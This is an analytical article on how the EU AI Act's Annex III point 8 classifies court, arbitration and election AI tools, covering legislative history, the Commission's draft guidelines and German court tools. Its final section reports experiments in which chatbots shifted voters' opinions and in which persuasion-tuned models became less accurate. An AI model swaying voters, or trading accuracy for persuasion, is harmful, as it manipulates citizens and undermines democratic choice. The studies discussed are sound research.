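# AI in Courts and Elections under the EU AI Act: Annex III, Point 8

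## What point 8 says and how elections came to be in it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. The *AI Act* overview page of the European Commission, the EU executive that drafts its laws, describes four levels. At the top level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. Companies and public bodies may sell and use systems at the second level, called high-risk, if the systems meet a set of requirements. Systems at the third level carry only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The Act leaves the rest largely unregulated.

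Annex III lists the uses that make an AI system high-risk in its own right. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, can be classed as high-risk by a separate route. Point 8, the last of the annex's eight areas, is headed "Administration of justice and democratic processes" and has two items. Point 8(a) covers AI that helps judges, arbitrators and the like to research facts and law and to apply the law to the facts. Point 8(b) covers AI meant to influence elections, referendums or the way people vote. The rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026.

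The label "high-risk" causes some confusion because it sounds like a step short of a ban, but it means that a system is permitted subject to conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the main official guide to the list, makes this point. Four years earlier, Benifei and Tudorache (2022), the two members who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, wrote in *Draft Report* that nobody should see high-risk systems as undesirable, since meeting the requirements makes them more trustworthy and more likely to succeed on the market. The reason they give is promotional, but their legal point is right.

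### Provider, deployer and intended purpose

The Act divides duties between two main parties. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a software firm builds a drafting assistant and a regional court uses it, the firm is the provider and the court is the deployer. A court that commissions its own tool and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

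Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider designs and presents it for, as shown in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Nearly every item in Annex III contains the words "intended to be used", which the European Commission treats as identical to "intended purpose". The provider therefore has to classify the system before it goes on the market or into service.

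The list is also closed. A use that is not in Annex III stays outside this class, even if it looks just as dangerous as the listed uses, until the Commission adds it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation with its own conditions.

### Point 8(a): courts and dispute resolution

The court item in *Annex III* covers systems "intended to be used by a judicial authority or on their behalf". The Act does not define a judicial authority, but the working meaning is a court or another body exercising judicial functions. The words "on their behalf" deal with outsourcing. The European Commission explains that such wording covers private firms that do part of a public authority's work for it, since a provider could otherwise avoid the rules by selling only to the contractor. A research tool sold only to law firms is not covered, even if it does exactly what a judge's tool does.

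The system must be meant to help the authority with two tasks, which the item joins with "and". One is to research and interpret the facts and the law, and the other is to apply the law to a specific case. A strict reader could conclude from the "and" that a system has to do both. The European Commission, on its page of examples for point 8, takes the looser view that either is enough. The difference matters for a tool that helps a judge interpret the facts without proposing how the law applies to them.

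The last clause extends the item to systems used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution" (ADR). ADR means settling a dispute outside court with the help of an impartial body, for example through arbitration or mediation.

The reasons are in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law in which the legislators explain themselves. Recitals guide interpretation but cannot override the articles and annexes. In *Recital 61* the legislators name bias, error and opacity as the dangers of AI in court, and the right to a fair trial and to an effective remedy among the things at stake. They also set two limits that are missing from point 8(a) itself:

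- ADR tools count only where the outcome of the proceedings has legal effects for the parties.
- Purely ancillary administrative work stays out if it does not affect the administration of justice in individual cases. Anonymising judgments and handling communication between staff are two of the examples.

The same recital contains the often-cited principle that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that the final decision must remain a human activity. Point 8(a) adds no separate ban to enforce this principle.

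### Point 8(b): elections and referendums

Point 8(b) covers AI systems meant to influence either the "outcome" of an election or referendum or people's "voting behaviour". It doesn't specify who must use the system, so the provider or deployer could be a party, an advertising agency, a foreign government or an individual developer promoting a cause. It also doesn't require deception, so a tool for honest persuasion can be covered.

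A second sentence excludes systems whose output people do not encounter directly, such as tools that "organise, optimise or structure political campaigns from an administrative or logistical point of view". The exclusion depends on direct exposure, so it applies to software that schedules rallies but not to a chatbot that canvasses voters.

Recital 62 justifies the election item by the risk of undue outside interference with the right to vote and of harm to democracy and the rule of law. It cites Article 39 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights for the right to vote. That article concerns only elections to the European Parliament, but point 8(b) also covers national and local votes. Under the recital, the EU's separate regulation on political advertising, Regulation (EU) 2024/900, applies alongside the AI Act.

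### The filter

A match with point 8(a) or 8(b) does not quite settle the matter. Article 6(3), known as the filter, lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system has to meet at least one of four conditions, for which recital 53 supplies examples:

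- **(a)** It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or spotting duplicates.
- **(b)** It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as the language of a finished document.
- **(c)** It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. The recital's example is a check on whether a teacher has strayed from their usual grading pattern.
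- **(d)** It does preparatory work for an assessment that Annex III covers, such as indexing, searching or translating files.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, however modest its task, so the filter cannot exempt it. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like people's preferences or likely behaviour. *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, warns that the filter could turn out narrower than many providers expect.

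Providers cannot avoid the list by splitting a product into harmless parts. Where several AI systems work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, the European Commission assesses them as one system. It applies the same rule to AI agents that coordinate through linked actions. The Commission gives the example of a tool for judges who face many near-identical claims. The first module extracts the facts and groups the claims, the second finds similar past decisions, and the third suggests text for the judgment. The first module could use condition (d) if it stood alone, because grouping claims is preparatory work, but in this tool it is part of a high-risk system. A procedural function linked to such a system keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not structure or feed output that materially influences the case. The rule is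 a sensible way to prevent avoidance, though "genuinely separable" will be awkward to apply to software whose parts constantly call on each other.

Human review does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission reasons that a person checking the output does not change what the system is for. Human oversight is also one of the requirements for high-risk systems, so it can hardly exempt a system from them. This is nearly obvious for point 8(a), because a system that assists a judge has a human decision-maker by definition. If that were enough for an exemption, point 8(a) would cover nothing. The kind of human involvement can still be evidence under the filter that a task is procedural or preparatory, or only improves finished work.

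### How elections got onto the list

The Commission published its proposal for the Act on 21 April 2021. Point 8 already had its present heading, which includes democratic processes, but the only item under it concerned courts. That item covered AI systems "intended to assist a judicial authority" with the same two tasks as today, and it did not mention elections or arbitration. The European Parliament (2024) printed this original wording in the left-hand column, beside its amendments.

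Elections were added to point 8 through the European Parliament. Two of its committees shared responsibility for the act, and their co-rapporteurs, the members who prepare Parliament's position, were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Their draft report of 20 April 2022 proposed two new items for point 8. One covered AI systems that political parties, candidates or public authorities would use, directly or through others, to influence votes in local, national or European Parliament elections. The other covered AI systems that process or count ballots.

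Benifei and Tudorache gave their reason in one sentence of the explanatory statement at the end of the report, writing that such systems could influence a large number of citizens and so "impact the very functioning of our democracy". This reason suits persuasion better than ballot counting, which influences nobody and where the worry is presumably error or tampering. They also described the draft as holding the points on which they could easily agree, so they apparently did not disagree about the election item.

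The member states' governments, who meet in the Council, did not take up the idea. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) is the note that put their common position before ministers for adoption on 6 December 2022. It records three deletions from Annex III, two additions (critical digital infrastructure, and life and health insurance) and some fine-tuning of other items. Neither addition concerns elections, although the note mentions the rapporteurs' draft report from that April. The filter in the present law grew out of the Council's proposal to consider whether a system's output was "purely accessory" to the action or decision in question.

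Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. Three of them changed point 8:

- **Amendment 738** rewrote the court item. It added ADR, and it put administrative bodies next to judicial authorities.
- **Amendment 739** is the election item, almost word for word as it stands today. Compared with the draft of 2022, it drops the list of users and adds referendums and the outcome of the vote. It also brings in the exclusion for systems whose output people do not meet directly.
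- **Amendment 740** covered recommender systems, the software that selects which posts a user sees, on social media platforms that the EU has designated as very large. The threshold for that status is 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The exclusion for logistical tools therefore originated in Parliament, during the fourteen months between the draft report and the vote. Parliament probably added it because the item's wider wording, which covered any system meant to influence the outcome of an election, would otherwise have included nearly all campaign software, even tools for scheduling volunteers.

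By June 2023 Parliament had dropped ballot counting, so the Council never had to refuse it. Parliament had also dropped a separate proposal in the draft report to classify deepfakes and machine-written articles that pass for human work as high-risk.

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 9 December 2023. Parliament passed the law on 13 March 2024 and the Council adopted it on 21 May, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act*. The table compares the Commission's proposal and Parliament's two texts with the final text.

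| Use of AI | Commission, April 2021 | Draft report, April 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping judges with facts and law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Helping administrative bodies in the same way | No | No | Yes | No |
| Similar use in ADR | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Influencing votes | No | Only for parties, candidates and public authorities | Yes, whoever the user is | Yes, whoever the user is |
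| Exclusion for logistical campaign tools | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Counting ballots | No | Yes | No | No |
| Recommender systems of very large social media platforms | No | No | Yes | No |

Parliament's election item reached the final version with only small changes in wording. The June text gave the example of an excluded tool used to "organise, optimise and structure" campaigns from an administrative "and" logistic point of view. The final version replaces "and" with "or" in both places, so a tool that does only one of these things fits the example.

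The two dropped provisions matter more. Without administrative bodies, point 8(a) does not cover a tax office or planning authority that uses AI to apply the law to someone's case, unless it is exercising judicial functions. Other parts of *Annex III* cover some administrative decisions, such as those on public benefits (point 5) and asylum applications (point 7), but only for the specific uses they list. Without Amendment 740, a platform's ordinary feed is high-risk only if it is intended to influence votes, even if the platform is huge and voters read it. Negotiations of this kind take place behind closed doors, so the motive can only be guessed at. One possibility is that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already obliges very large platforms to assess the risks their systems pose to elections.

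### The status of the Commission's guidelines

The European Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines, with practical examples, on classifying AI systems as high-risk. On 26 January, Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general at the Commission, had hinted at a delay and said that the guidance needed to provide legal certainty, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's article *European Commission's draft guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems*. The Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026, in three parts: general principles, regulated products and Annex III. In the Annex III part, point 8(a) takes up about eleven pages and point 8(b) about five.

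The Commission extended the deadline for comments from 23 June, the date older summaries still give, to 23 July. It has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, an article from the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy. As of early December, the Commission's website still offers the draft.

Even the final guidelines will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the firm expects the national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, to follow the Commission's reading. Secure Privacy advises providers who depart from the guidelines to keep their reasons on file, which seems right. For point 8, the Commission may be most open to challenge on its view that a court tool needs to perform only one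 of the two tasks in point 8(a) to be covered, since the legislators joined them with "and".

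## How to tell whether a court or arbitration tool is high-risk

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can check a tool against point 8(a) by asking, in order, who will use it, whether it helps with judicial reasoning or only with clerical work, and whether the filter exempts it. For arbitration and other ADR tools, the provider also asks what legal effect the outcome has.

A tool can be high-risk only if it is an AI system. The presidents of Germany's higher regional courts (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, 2026) point out that programs consisting only of if-then rules fall outside the Act. A court-fee calculator with a hand-written table of rates would be an example.

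### Who will use the tool

Following the case law of the Court of Justice, the European Commission defines a judicial authority as an independent body, established by law, that can make binding decisions in the administration of justice. This includes courts at every level, including constitutional courts, and in some countries special tribunals. A body counts as a judicial authority only while it performs judicial functions.

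The Commission treats data protection and competition authorities as administrative bodies and leaves them out of point 8(a), even though they decide cases. If someone challenges one of their decisions in court, a tool that helps the judges review it can still fall under point 8(a). The Commission also leaves out the bodies that manage the judiciary, and notaries, who in the Court's view have no power to decide a dispute between the parties. Court staff can be covered even though they are not judges. Kiejnich-Kruk (2026), in *The AI Act*, a legal analysis from Poland, includes registrars, assistants and trainees who support adjudication.

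Prosecutors normally belong under point 6 of Annex III, on law enforcement, but they may also count as a judicial authority, depending on how independent they are and what they use the tool for. The Commission refers to rulings on the European Arrest Warrant, under which one EU country hands a suspect over to another. In 2019 the Court held that certain German prosecutors' offices were not independent enough to issue these warrants because the executive could influence their decisions, even though no minister had given an instruction in the cases at hand. The same product could therefore fall under point 8(a) in a country with independent prosecutors but not in Germany.

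The Commission counts criminal courts as both judicial and law enforcement authorities. A provider selling to them therefore also has to check point 6, which covers, among other things, tools for evaluating the reliability of evidence.

An expert acts on a court's behalf if the court appoints the expert, sets the task and controls how it is done. The parties' own experts and lawyers do not. For example, a psychologist might use AI to analyse interviews for a report in a custody case. The tool can come under point 8(a) if the court commissioned the report to help it decide, but not if one parent did, even though the judge may read both reports with equal care. The rule is clear enough to apply, but it depends on who the expert is working for, not on how much the report influences the judge.

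### Judicial reasoning or clerical work

A tool "assists" a court only if its help has a fairly direct link to judicial reasoning or decision-making, though it does not have to recommend a result. The Commission distinguishes between finding material, for example by organising files or retrieving statutes, and interpreting it. A system interprets when it gives the material a meaning, resolves an ambiguity or draws a legal conclusion, as when it suggests relevant precedents for the facts of a case.

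The Commission reads "applying the law" broadly, so helping with a single element of a case counts. Kiejnich-Kruk gives the examples of a system that might suggest which liability regime governs the facts, or whether a contract term is prohibited.

Clerical work includes sending documents, checking court fee payments and processing electronic signatures. The Commission also lists chatbots that tell visitors to a court's website about deadlines and required documents, and tools that turn a judgment into a readable press release.

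### Whether one task is enough

Point 8(a) joins its two tasks, researching the law and applying it, with "and", but the European Commission treats either as enough. It reasons that the tasks are distinct and that help with either can matter a great deal to an individual decision. The wording of its draft is inconsistent, however. The Commission repeats the "and" where it first sets out the conditions for courts and for ADR, but calls the tasks alternatives in the detailed explanation and uses "or" in the last paragraph on ADR.

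The strict reading has reasonable support. The legislators used "or" twice in the same sentence, once for tools used on a court's behalf and once for ADR, so they could have used it again if they had meant an alternative. Annex III is also a closed list, which is a reason not to read its wording broadly.

The looser reading still seems better, because the strict one makes the words about research almost redundant. Nobody can apply the law to facts without interpreting both, and the Commission describes applying the law as a combination of the two. If the legislators had wanted to cover only tools that also apply the law, they could have mentioned application alone. Kiejnich-Kruk also lists researching the facts, researching the law and applying the law as separate areas of use. The journal accepted that article in March 2026, before the draft came out.

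The Commission's four examples of high-risk court tools would be high-risk on either reading of the "and" in point 8(a), because each helps with both interpretation and application. The dispute matters for tools that help only with interpretation, such as one that condenses the parties' main arguments or explains a conflict between two lines of precedent. A provider who treats such a tool as outside point 8(a) because of the "and" risks the Court of Justice later ruling otherwise.

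### The filter in court

If a tool is for a court and helps with either task, the provider can still check whether it meets any of the filter's four conditions. Sorting new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance, is both a narrow procedural task and a preparatory one. Extracting the names of parties and witnesses so that clerks can send out summonses is a narrow procedural task, though point 8(a) may not cover it in the first place.

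The sorting tool loses its exemption if it also recommends whether a claim is admissible, even if court staff review the recommendation, because admissibility requires a substantive assessment and is close to the final decision. The tool keeps its exemption if its admissibility checks are only technical.

A tool that drafts orders for payment gets no exemption, even though nobody disputes the debt and the work is among the most routine a court does. The Commission considers how close the tool comes to the decision, regardless of how difficult the case is or how much money is at stake.

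### A mass-claims tool, step by step

The questions can be applied together to the Commission's three-module tool for near-identical claims, described in the previous section. Suppose thousands of passengers sue over cancelled flights, and each claim passes through the tool's extraction, search and drafting modules in turn. The search module also looks for patterns in the legal reasoning of earlier decisions, and the drafting module bases its suggestions on how those cases ended.

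The users are judges, so the answer to the first question is yes. If a provider sold the modules separately, only the extraction module could clearly use the filter. The search module probably could not, because it matches precedents to facts and identifies legal reasoning. The drafting module plainly helps to apply the law.

The extraction module loses its exemption inside the combined system because its mistakes can affect the decision the system proposes. If the module records a technical fault as bad weather, the search module finds the wrong precedents and the drafting module may propose rejecting a valid claim. In a stand-alone sorting tool, the same mistake would put a file in the wrong pile, where a judge reading it would have a fair chance of noticing.

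### OLGA and Frauke

German courts already use tools of this kind. OLGA, short for "Higher Regional Court Assistant" in German, began in 2022 at the Higher Regional Court of Stuttgart, which was flooded with appeals over cars whose software allegedly cut emissions only during official tests. Spoenle (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called ‘Dieselgate’ scandal*, describes how it works:

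1. OLGA reads the first-instance judgment, the grounds of appeal and the response.
2. It looks for details that the judges have chosen in advance, such as the engine type, the emissions standard and whether the manufacturer recalled the car. Judges can see where in the file it found each one.
3. It assigns the appeal to a category that the judges have defined from their own case law. If the details conflict, it leaves the choice to the judge.
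4. For appeals that the court plans to reject without a hearing, it inserts details such as price and mileage into a standard decision.

In June 2023 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed buyers to claim 5% to 15% of the purchase price even where the manufacturer had not acted intentionally. The project team then planned for OLGA to also obtain a car's residual value from a commercial database, calculate the damage with the court's formulas, and flag cases in which no damage was left because the buyer had already used the car enough. After a 2024 trial limited to 100 cases per specialised panel, the court gradually extended the new procedure to all pending appeals.

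Of more than 28,000 appeals, fewer than 5,000 remained in autumn 2025. Spoenle attributes much of the drop to OLGA, but there is no comparison with a court that worked without it. The 2023 ruling had also settled the law, which by itself makes appeals easier to resolve. In Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2023), a state parliament paper, the justice ministry calls OLGA a success based on judges' estimates that the existing staff would need many years to clear the backlog without it. The ministry reports no measured time saving, and neither source gives an error rate, which would be more useful for judging the risk.

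OLGA, as Spoenle describes it, is probably high-risk as a whole. Spoenle compares it to a legal assistant and stresses that judges always decide, but under the Commission's approach that does not settle the classification. Extracting details and grouping appeals would probably be preparatory work. Filling in standard decisions looks much more like the Commission's high-risk example of drafts that rely on structured case data and legal templates, and flagging claims that must fail for lack of damage is even closer to applying the law. Judges wrote the damage formulas, so these might not count as AI on their own, but they use facts that the AI has extracted.

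Less is public about Frauke. A presentation by IBM (2024), which developed OLGA, gives Frauke's full name as "Frankfurts Urteilskonfigurator elektronisch", or Frankfurt's electronic judgment configurator. Spoenle mentions it among projects to speed up air passenger claims at courts near large airports, but gives no results. If the name is accurate and Frauke assembles text for judgments from the facts of a claim, it belongs with the drafting tools. If it consists only of fixed rules, it may not be an AI system.

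### Harder cases

The AI Act Service Desk's page *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, on the Commission's help site for the Act, gives the same examples as the draft. Several examples come in pairs, in which one added function changes whether the tool is high-risk.

| Tool | The Commission's view | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Case-law search by keyword or area of law | Outside point 8(a) | Selecting precedents by analysing the facts of the case |
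| Transcribing hearings and searching the transcript | Outside | Summarising or selecting the key arguments |
| Assigning cases by specialism, workload and holidays | Outside | Assessing jurisdiction, or whether a case needs a panel |
| Building a timeline of events from the evidence | Outside | Evaluating the evidence or drawing conclusions from it |
| Comparing a judge's draft judgment with the file to find factual questions it missed | Covered but exempt | Suggesting answers or assessing credibility |

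The draft is weakest on search tools, which it treats inconsistently. In explaining "researching", the European Commission says that advanced search tools are generally not covered. But in one of its examples, it treats an "advanced search engine" for a public case-law database as covered, then exempts it because it performs a narrow procedural task. The difference matters because a provider has to justify an exemption, but doesn't need one for a tool that is outside the list.

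These passages are hard to reconcile. The exempt search engine also writes summaries and accepts questions in ordinary language, but elsewhere the Commission says that a system which identifies the relevant legal aspects and summarises the text is likely to be high-risk. A judge can also type the facts of a case into a search box that accepts ordinary language. If the engine then ranks precedents by how well they fit those facts, it does what the Commission describes as high-risk selection, although it doesn't suggest how the precedents apply. Until the final guidelines clear this up, it seems safest to treat keyword search as outside the high-risk category, to document an exemption for general summaries, and to treat any tool that takes in the facts of a pending case as high-risk.

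The timeline example is also generous, because to build one chronology from several documents, a system has to decide whether two witnesses are describing the same meeting and which date to use if they disagree. Those decisions are hard to separate from resolving an ambiguity, which the Commission itself lists as a sign of interpretation. Kiejnich-Kruk treats the reconstruction of facts as part of adjudication, which suggests that a tool supporting it would be high-risk. A timeline that lists every conflicting date with its source fits the Commission's example much better than one that picks a date.

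The Commission concedes that transcription errors can affect fundamental rights, but holds that this does not change the system's purpose. Kiejnich-Kruk also leaves transcription and machine translation outside point 8(a). That is a fair reading of the text, but it means a transcription tool that drops the word "not" from a witness's answer is exempt from the requirements, while a tool that summarises the answer correctly may have to meet them.

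The check on a draft judgment relies on the filter's condition that the tool improve completed human work. But a judge who gets a list of missed questions may reopen the reasoning and reach a different result, in which case the work may not have been complete. The exemption is easier to defend if the judge has already written a full draft and the tool only points out gaps.

### Who gets the classification wrong, and why

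The Commission wants to catch tools that bring bias, error or opacity into decisions while leaving routine software alone. Kiejnich-Kruk broadly accepts that aim and agrees that only tools able to affect a decision should be high-risk, but argues that the Act's terms are unclear and that the people applying them have an incentive to choose a lighter class, because high-risk status brings extensive duties. The danger of misclassification is acute in courts, because the filter depends on whether a system materially influences a decision, and a court's main work is making decisions.

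Kiejnich-Kruk supports this with 2025 research by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which found that risk assessments are often informal and look mostly at privacy and data protection. None of the law enforcement respondents mentioned the presumption of innocence or the right to defence. The research did not cover how court tools are classified, so it supports the worry only indirectly, but people who overlook those rights are unlikely to notice when a tool threatens them.

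Another objection concerns judicial independence. A private company decides which facts a system extracts and how it ranks precedents, so its design choices can shape judgments without anyone instructing a judge. Stuttgart reduced this risk by having judges choose OLGA's details and categories, but a court that buys a finished product may have much less say.

Kiejnich-Kruk recommends checks on how systems are classified, training for courts, and a "building blocks" strategy that separates high-risk tools from those a court can introduce with less effort. This strategy fits the Commission's approach only if the blocks really are separate. If a court buys a sorting tool and a drafting tool and then links them, the result may be the kind of combined system that the rule against splitting was meant to cover.

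There is good reason not to exempt a tool just because a person reviews its output. The presidents of the Oberlandesgerichte (higher regional courts) list automation bias, which is trusting a machine's output too readily, and hallucinations, which are false statements produced by language models, among the general risks of AI in the justice system. They say these risks follow directly from how modern AI works. Their paper presents the considered view of senior judges and does not measure how often such errors reach a judgment, but it supports the Commission's refusal to treat a judge's signature as a sufficient safeguard. It also suggests that the exemption for search engines that write summaries is rather optimistic, since a judge may rely on a false summary without opening the decision.

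### Arbitration, mediation and legal effects

In alternative dispute resolution (ADR), the same tasks count as high-risk as in court, but only if the outcome of the proceedings has legal effects for the parties. An arbitral award generally does, because it is final and binding and courts in other countries can enforce it under the New York Convention of 1958. If a complaints board uses the same software to write a recommendation that both sides may ignore, the software is not high-risk. The outcome only has to bind one side, as in consumer schemes whose decisions bind the trader but not the consumer.

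The European Commission treats a wide range of organisations as alternative dispute resolution (ADR) bodies, including commercial and investment arbitration bodies, labour conciliation services, equality bodies that handle discrimination disputes, and professional bodies that deal with complaints against doctors, lawyers or engineers.

Ultima Ratio, a Polish online arbitration court, is a clear case. Kiejnich-Kruk reports that its operators are developing an AI system that will draft awards with reasons, predict the likely outcome and show the arbitrator similar cases. The court belongs to a centre run by an association of notaries. Although notaries are not a judicial authority, the ADR part of point 8(a) covers the tool if the awards are binding.

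Whether mediation tools are high-risk is less certain. Mediation usually ends in a voluntary agreement, which would keep the tool outside point 8(a), but EU law lets the parties have their agreement made enforceable, with the same effect as a judgment. Some ADR bodies also offer both binding and non-binding procedures. The Commission recommends checking national law case by case. This is difficult for a provider, who must classify the product before selling it and cannot know what future parties will choose. A provider could limit the tool to non-binding procedures in its instructions and advertising. To sell to mediation centres across the EU without that limit, it would do better to assume that the tool is high-risk.

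Consumer ADR has a further safeguard that applies whether or not a tool is high-risk. Under 2025 amendments to the EU's consumer ADR directive, a body that uses automated means in its decision-making must tell the parties that it does so, and they can ask for a human to review the outcome. The rule also covers simple software that is not AI.

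## How to tell whether an election tool is high-risk

The Commission's draft guidelines set two conditions for point 8(b). The tool must be intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote, and people must be directly exposed to its output. A tool that meets both conditions may still be exempt under the filter in Article 6(3). The intention condition is harder to apply than the exposure condition for general chatbots, but easier for campaign software.

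### Intention and direct exposure

The European Commission requires that a system be specifically intended to influence voting behaviour, which includes which party or candidate people choose, whether they vote, and whether they cast a blank or invalid ballot. A system that could influence votes without being intended to does not qualify. A chatbot that encourages a rival party's supporters to stay at home meets this condition, even if it never recommends a party or candidate. The vote can be European, national, regional or local.

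Whether an election tool works doesn't matter, because there is no effect to measure when it is classified. If a firm advertises a chatbot as a way to win over undecided voters, the chatbot can be high-risk even if it never changes a vote.

The deployer's identity doesn't affect whether an election tool is high-risk, though the Commission expects parties, campaign organisations and candidates to be the main users. It assumes that media outlets will usually fall outside point 8(b), unless they have ties to a party or campaign, or offer a voting advice application, which asks people for their views and names the party or candidate that matches best.

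For the condition of direct exposure, the Commission never defines "directly", so a provider has to work out the meaning from the examples.

### A campaign suite, function by function

Suppose a firm sells a political party one product with five functions. The examples on the AI Act Service Desk cover each of them.

| Function | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling volunteers | Outside point 8(b) | Logistical work that voters never see |
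| Predicting donations from past donor records | Outside | Only campaign staff see the predictions |
| Drafting slogans | Outside, if the party reviews and publishes them | Helps to prepare campaign material |
| Targeting advertisements | High-risk | Meant to influence voters' opinions, usually by profiling them |
| Persuasive chatbot | High-risk | Talks to voters in order to win their support |

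The donation function probably profiles people, since it uses their records to predict what they will do, but it is outside point 8(b) and so doesn't need an exemption. The result would change if the firm adapted the function to predict which supporters might not vote and to send them reminders. The function would then be meant to affect turnout and would reach voters directly, and the profiling would rule out any exemption.

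The logistical exclusion does not cover software that itself delivers its output to voters. The Commission excludes the slogan tool because it assumes the tool does not disseminate what it writes. That assumption is wrong if the tool posts its slogans on social media without anyone at the party choosing them.

Selling the functions together also matters, because the Commission assesses linked modules as one system. The volunteer scheduler is easy to separate from the rest, but the slogan tool is not easy to separate if the chatbot uses its text in conversations or the targeting module tests its slogans on different audiences. The firm would do best to treat those three functions as one high-risk system. This is an inference, since the Commission wrote the rule for joint outputs that influence "an individual decision", a phrase that fits a court judgment better than an election.

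### Where the exclusion is hard to defend

The European Commission says that slogan-drafting tools are not intended to influence the outcome of an election. This is hard to accept, because campaign slogans have almost no other purpose. A better argument against classifying these tools as high-risk is that someone at the party decides whether to publish the text, so voters see the tool's output only indirectly. But voters may still read the tool's exact words, and the Commission says elsewhere that human review does not by itself change a system's classification.

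The Commission thinks that a tool which checks the tone of human-written campaign texts and suggests rewording may fall within point 8(b), but exempts it because it only improves finished work. This makes the exclusion look even stranger, because a provider would need an exemption for a tool that edits a slogan but not for one that writes it.

Voters see a targeted advertisement but not the calculation that selected them, so on a literal reading the exclusion could apply to targeting tools. The Commission presumably regards the delivery of the advertisement to a particular voter as the output. That interpretation fits software that places advertisements itself, but it fits less well when the software only gives a campaign manager a list of persuadable voters and staff do the rest.

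The European Partnership for Democracy, a network of pro-democracy organisations, objects to this gap. Its response to the draft, *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), calls for "Cambridge Analytica-style" voter analytics to count as high-risk whenever the results feed directly into messages to voters. (Cambridge Analytica was a British consultancy that used data from Facebook profiles in political campaigns.) The Commission's closest example excludes analysis by "sociological agencies" if its only function is to inform.

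The network's proposal would make classification depend on where the results of the analysis are used, which is close to the Commission's own rule on linked modules. But almost all campaign analysis eventually shapes some message. The Commission even counts software that selects a campaign's topics as logistical, although choosing topics is plainly a matter of persuasion. Covering every tool that feeds into a message would leave little of the exclusion that the legislators wrote into point 8(b).

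The Commission says that influencing an outcome can go beyond voting, and gives the redrawing of constituency boundaries as its example. A governing party that used AI to find the map that would win it the most seats would clearly intend to influence the outcome. But the map goes to officials or legislators, and voters may live with its consequences without ever seeing the tool's output. Since the Commission requires direct exposure in every case, such a tool probably fails the second condition, and the broad reading of "outcome" then achieves very little.

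Tools that only run an election, such as ballot scanners, are more clearly outside the high-risk category, because they are not meant to influence votes. The European Partnership for Democracy wants the final guidelines to also exclude tools that detect cyberattacks on election systems or check lists of eligible voters. Both would probably be outside the category already, for the same reason.

### How persuasive the covered tools are

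Two large sets of experiments from December 2025 support the decision to treat persuasive chatbots as high-risk. In the first, which Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*, 2,306 US citizens rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump before the 2024 election, exchanged messages with a chatbot that promoted one of the two, chosen at random, and then rated the candidates again. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) gives the results on a 100-point scale. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in the two previous elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump.

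Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The largest shift came from a test with 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both sets of experiments, Vargiu and Nai (2025) add that about a third of the effect remained a month later. They caution that real voters can ignore a chatbot and hear many competing messages. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), so the effect did not depend on hiding that aim.

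The second set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared their opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.34 to 10.60 percentage points. Extra training for persuasion also increased the effect, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

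Giving the model personal information about the participant increased its effect on opinion by only 0.43 points on average, so a provider cannot assume that a chatbot is harmless because it does no profiling. Conversations with the model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by AI. That is a gain of about 3 to 3.6 points, which implies that the messages alone moved opinion by roughly 7 points. This gives some reason to regulate chatbots more strictly than drafting tools, but drafted text is not harmless either.

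The 2025 experiments appeared in *Nature* and *Science*. A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found AI more persuasive, which suggests that AI's advantage extends to skilled human opponents.

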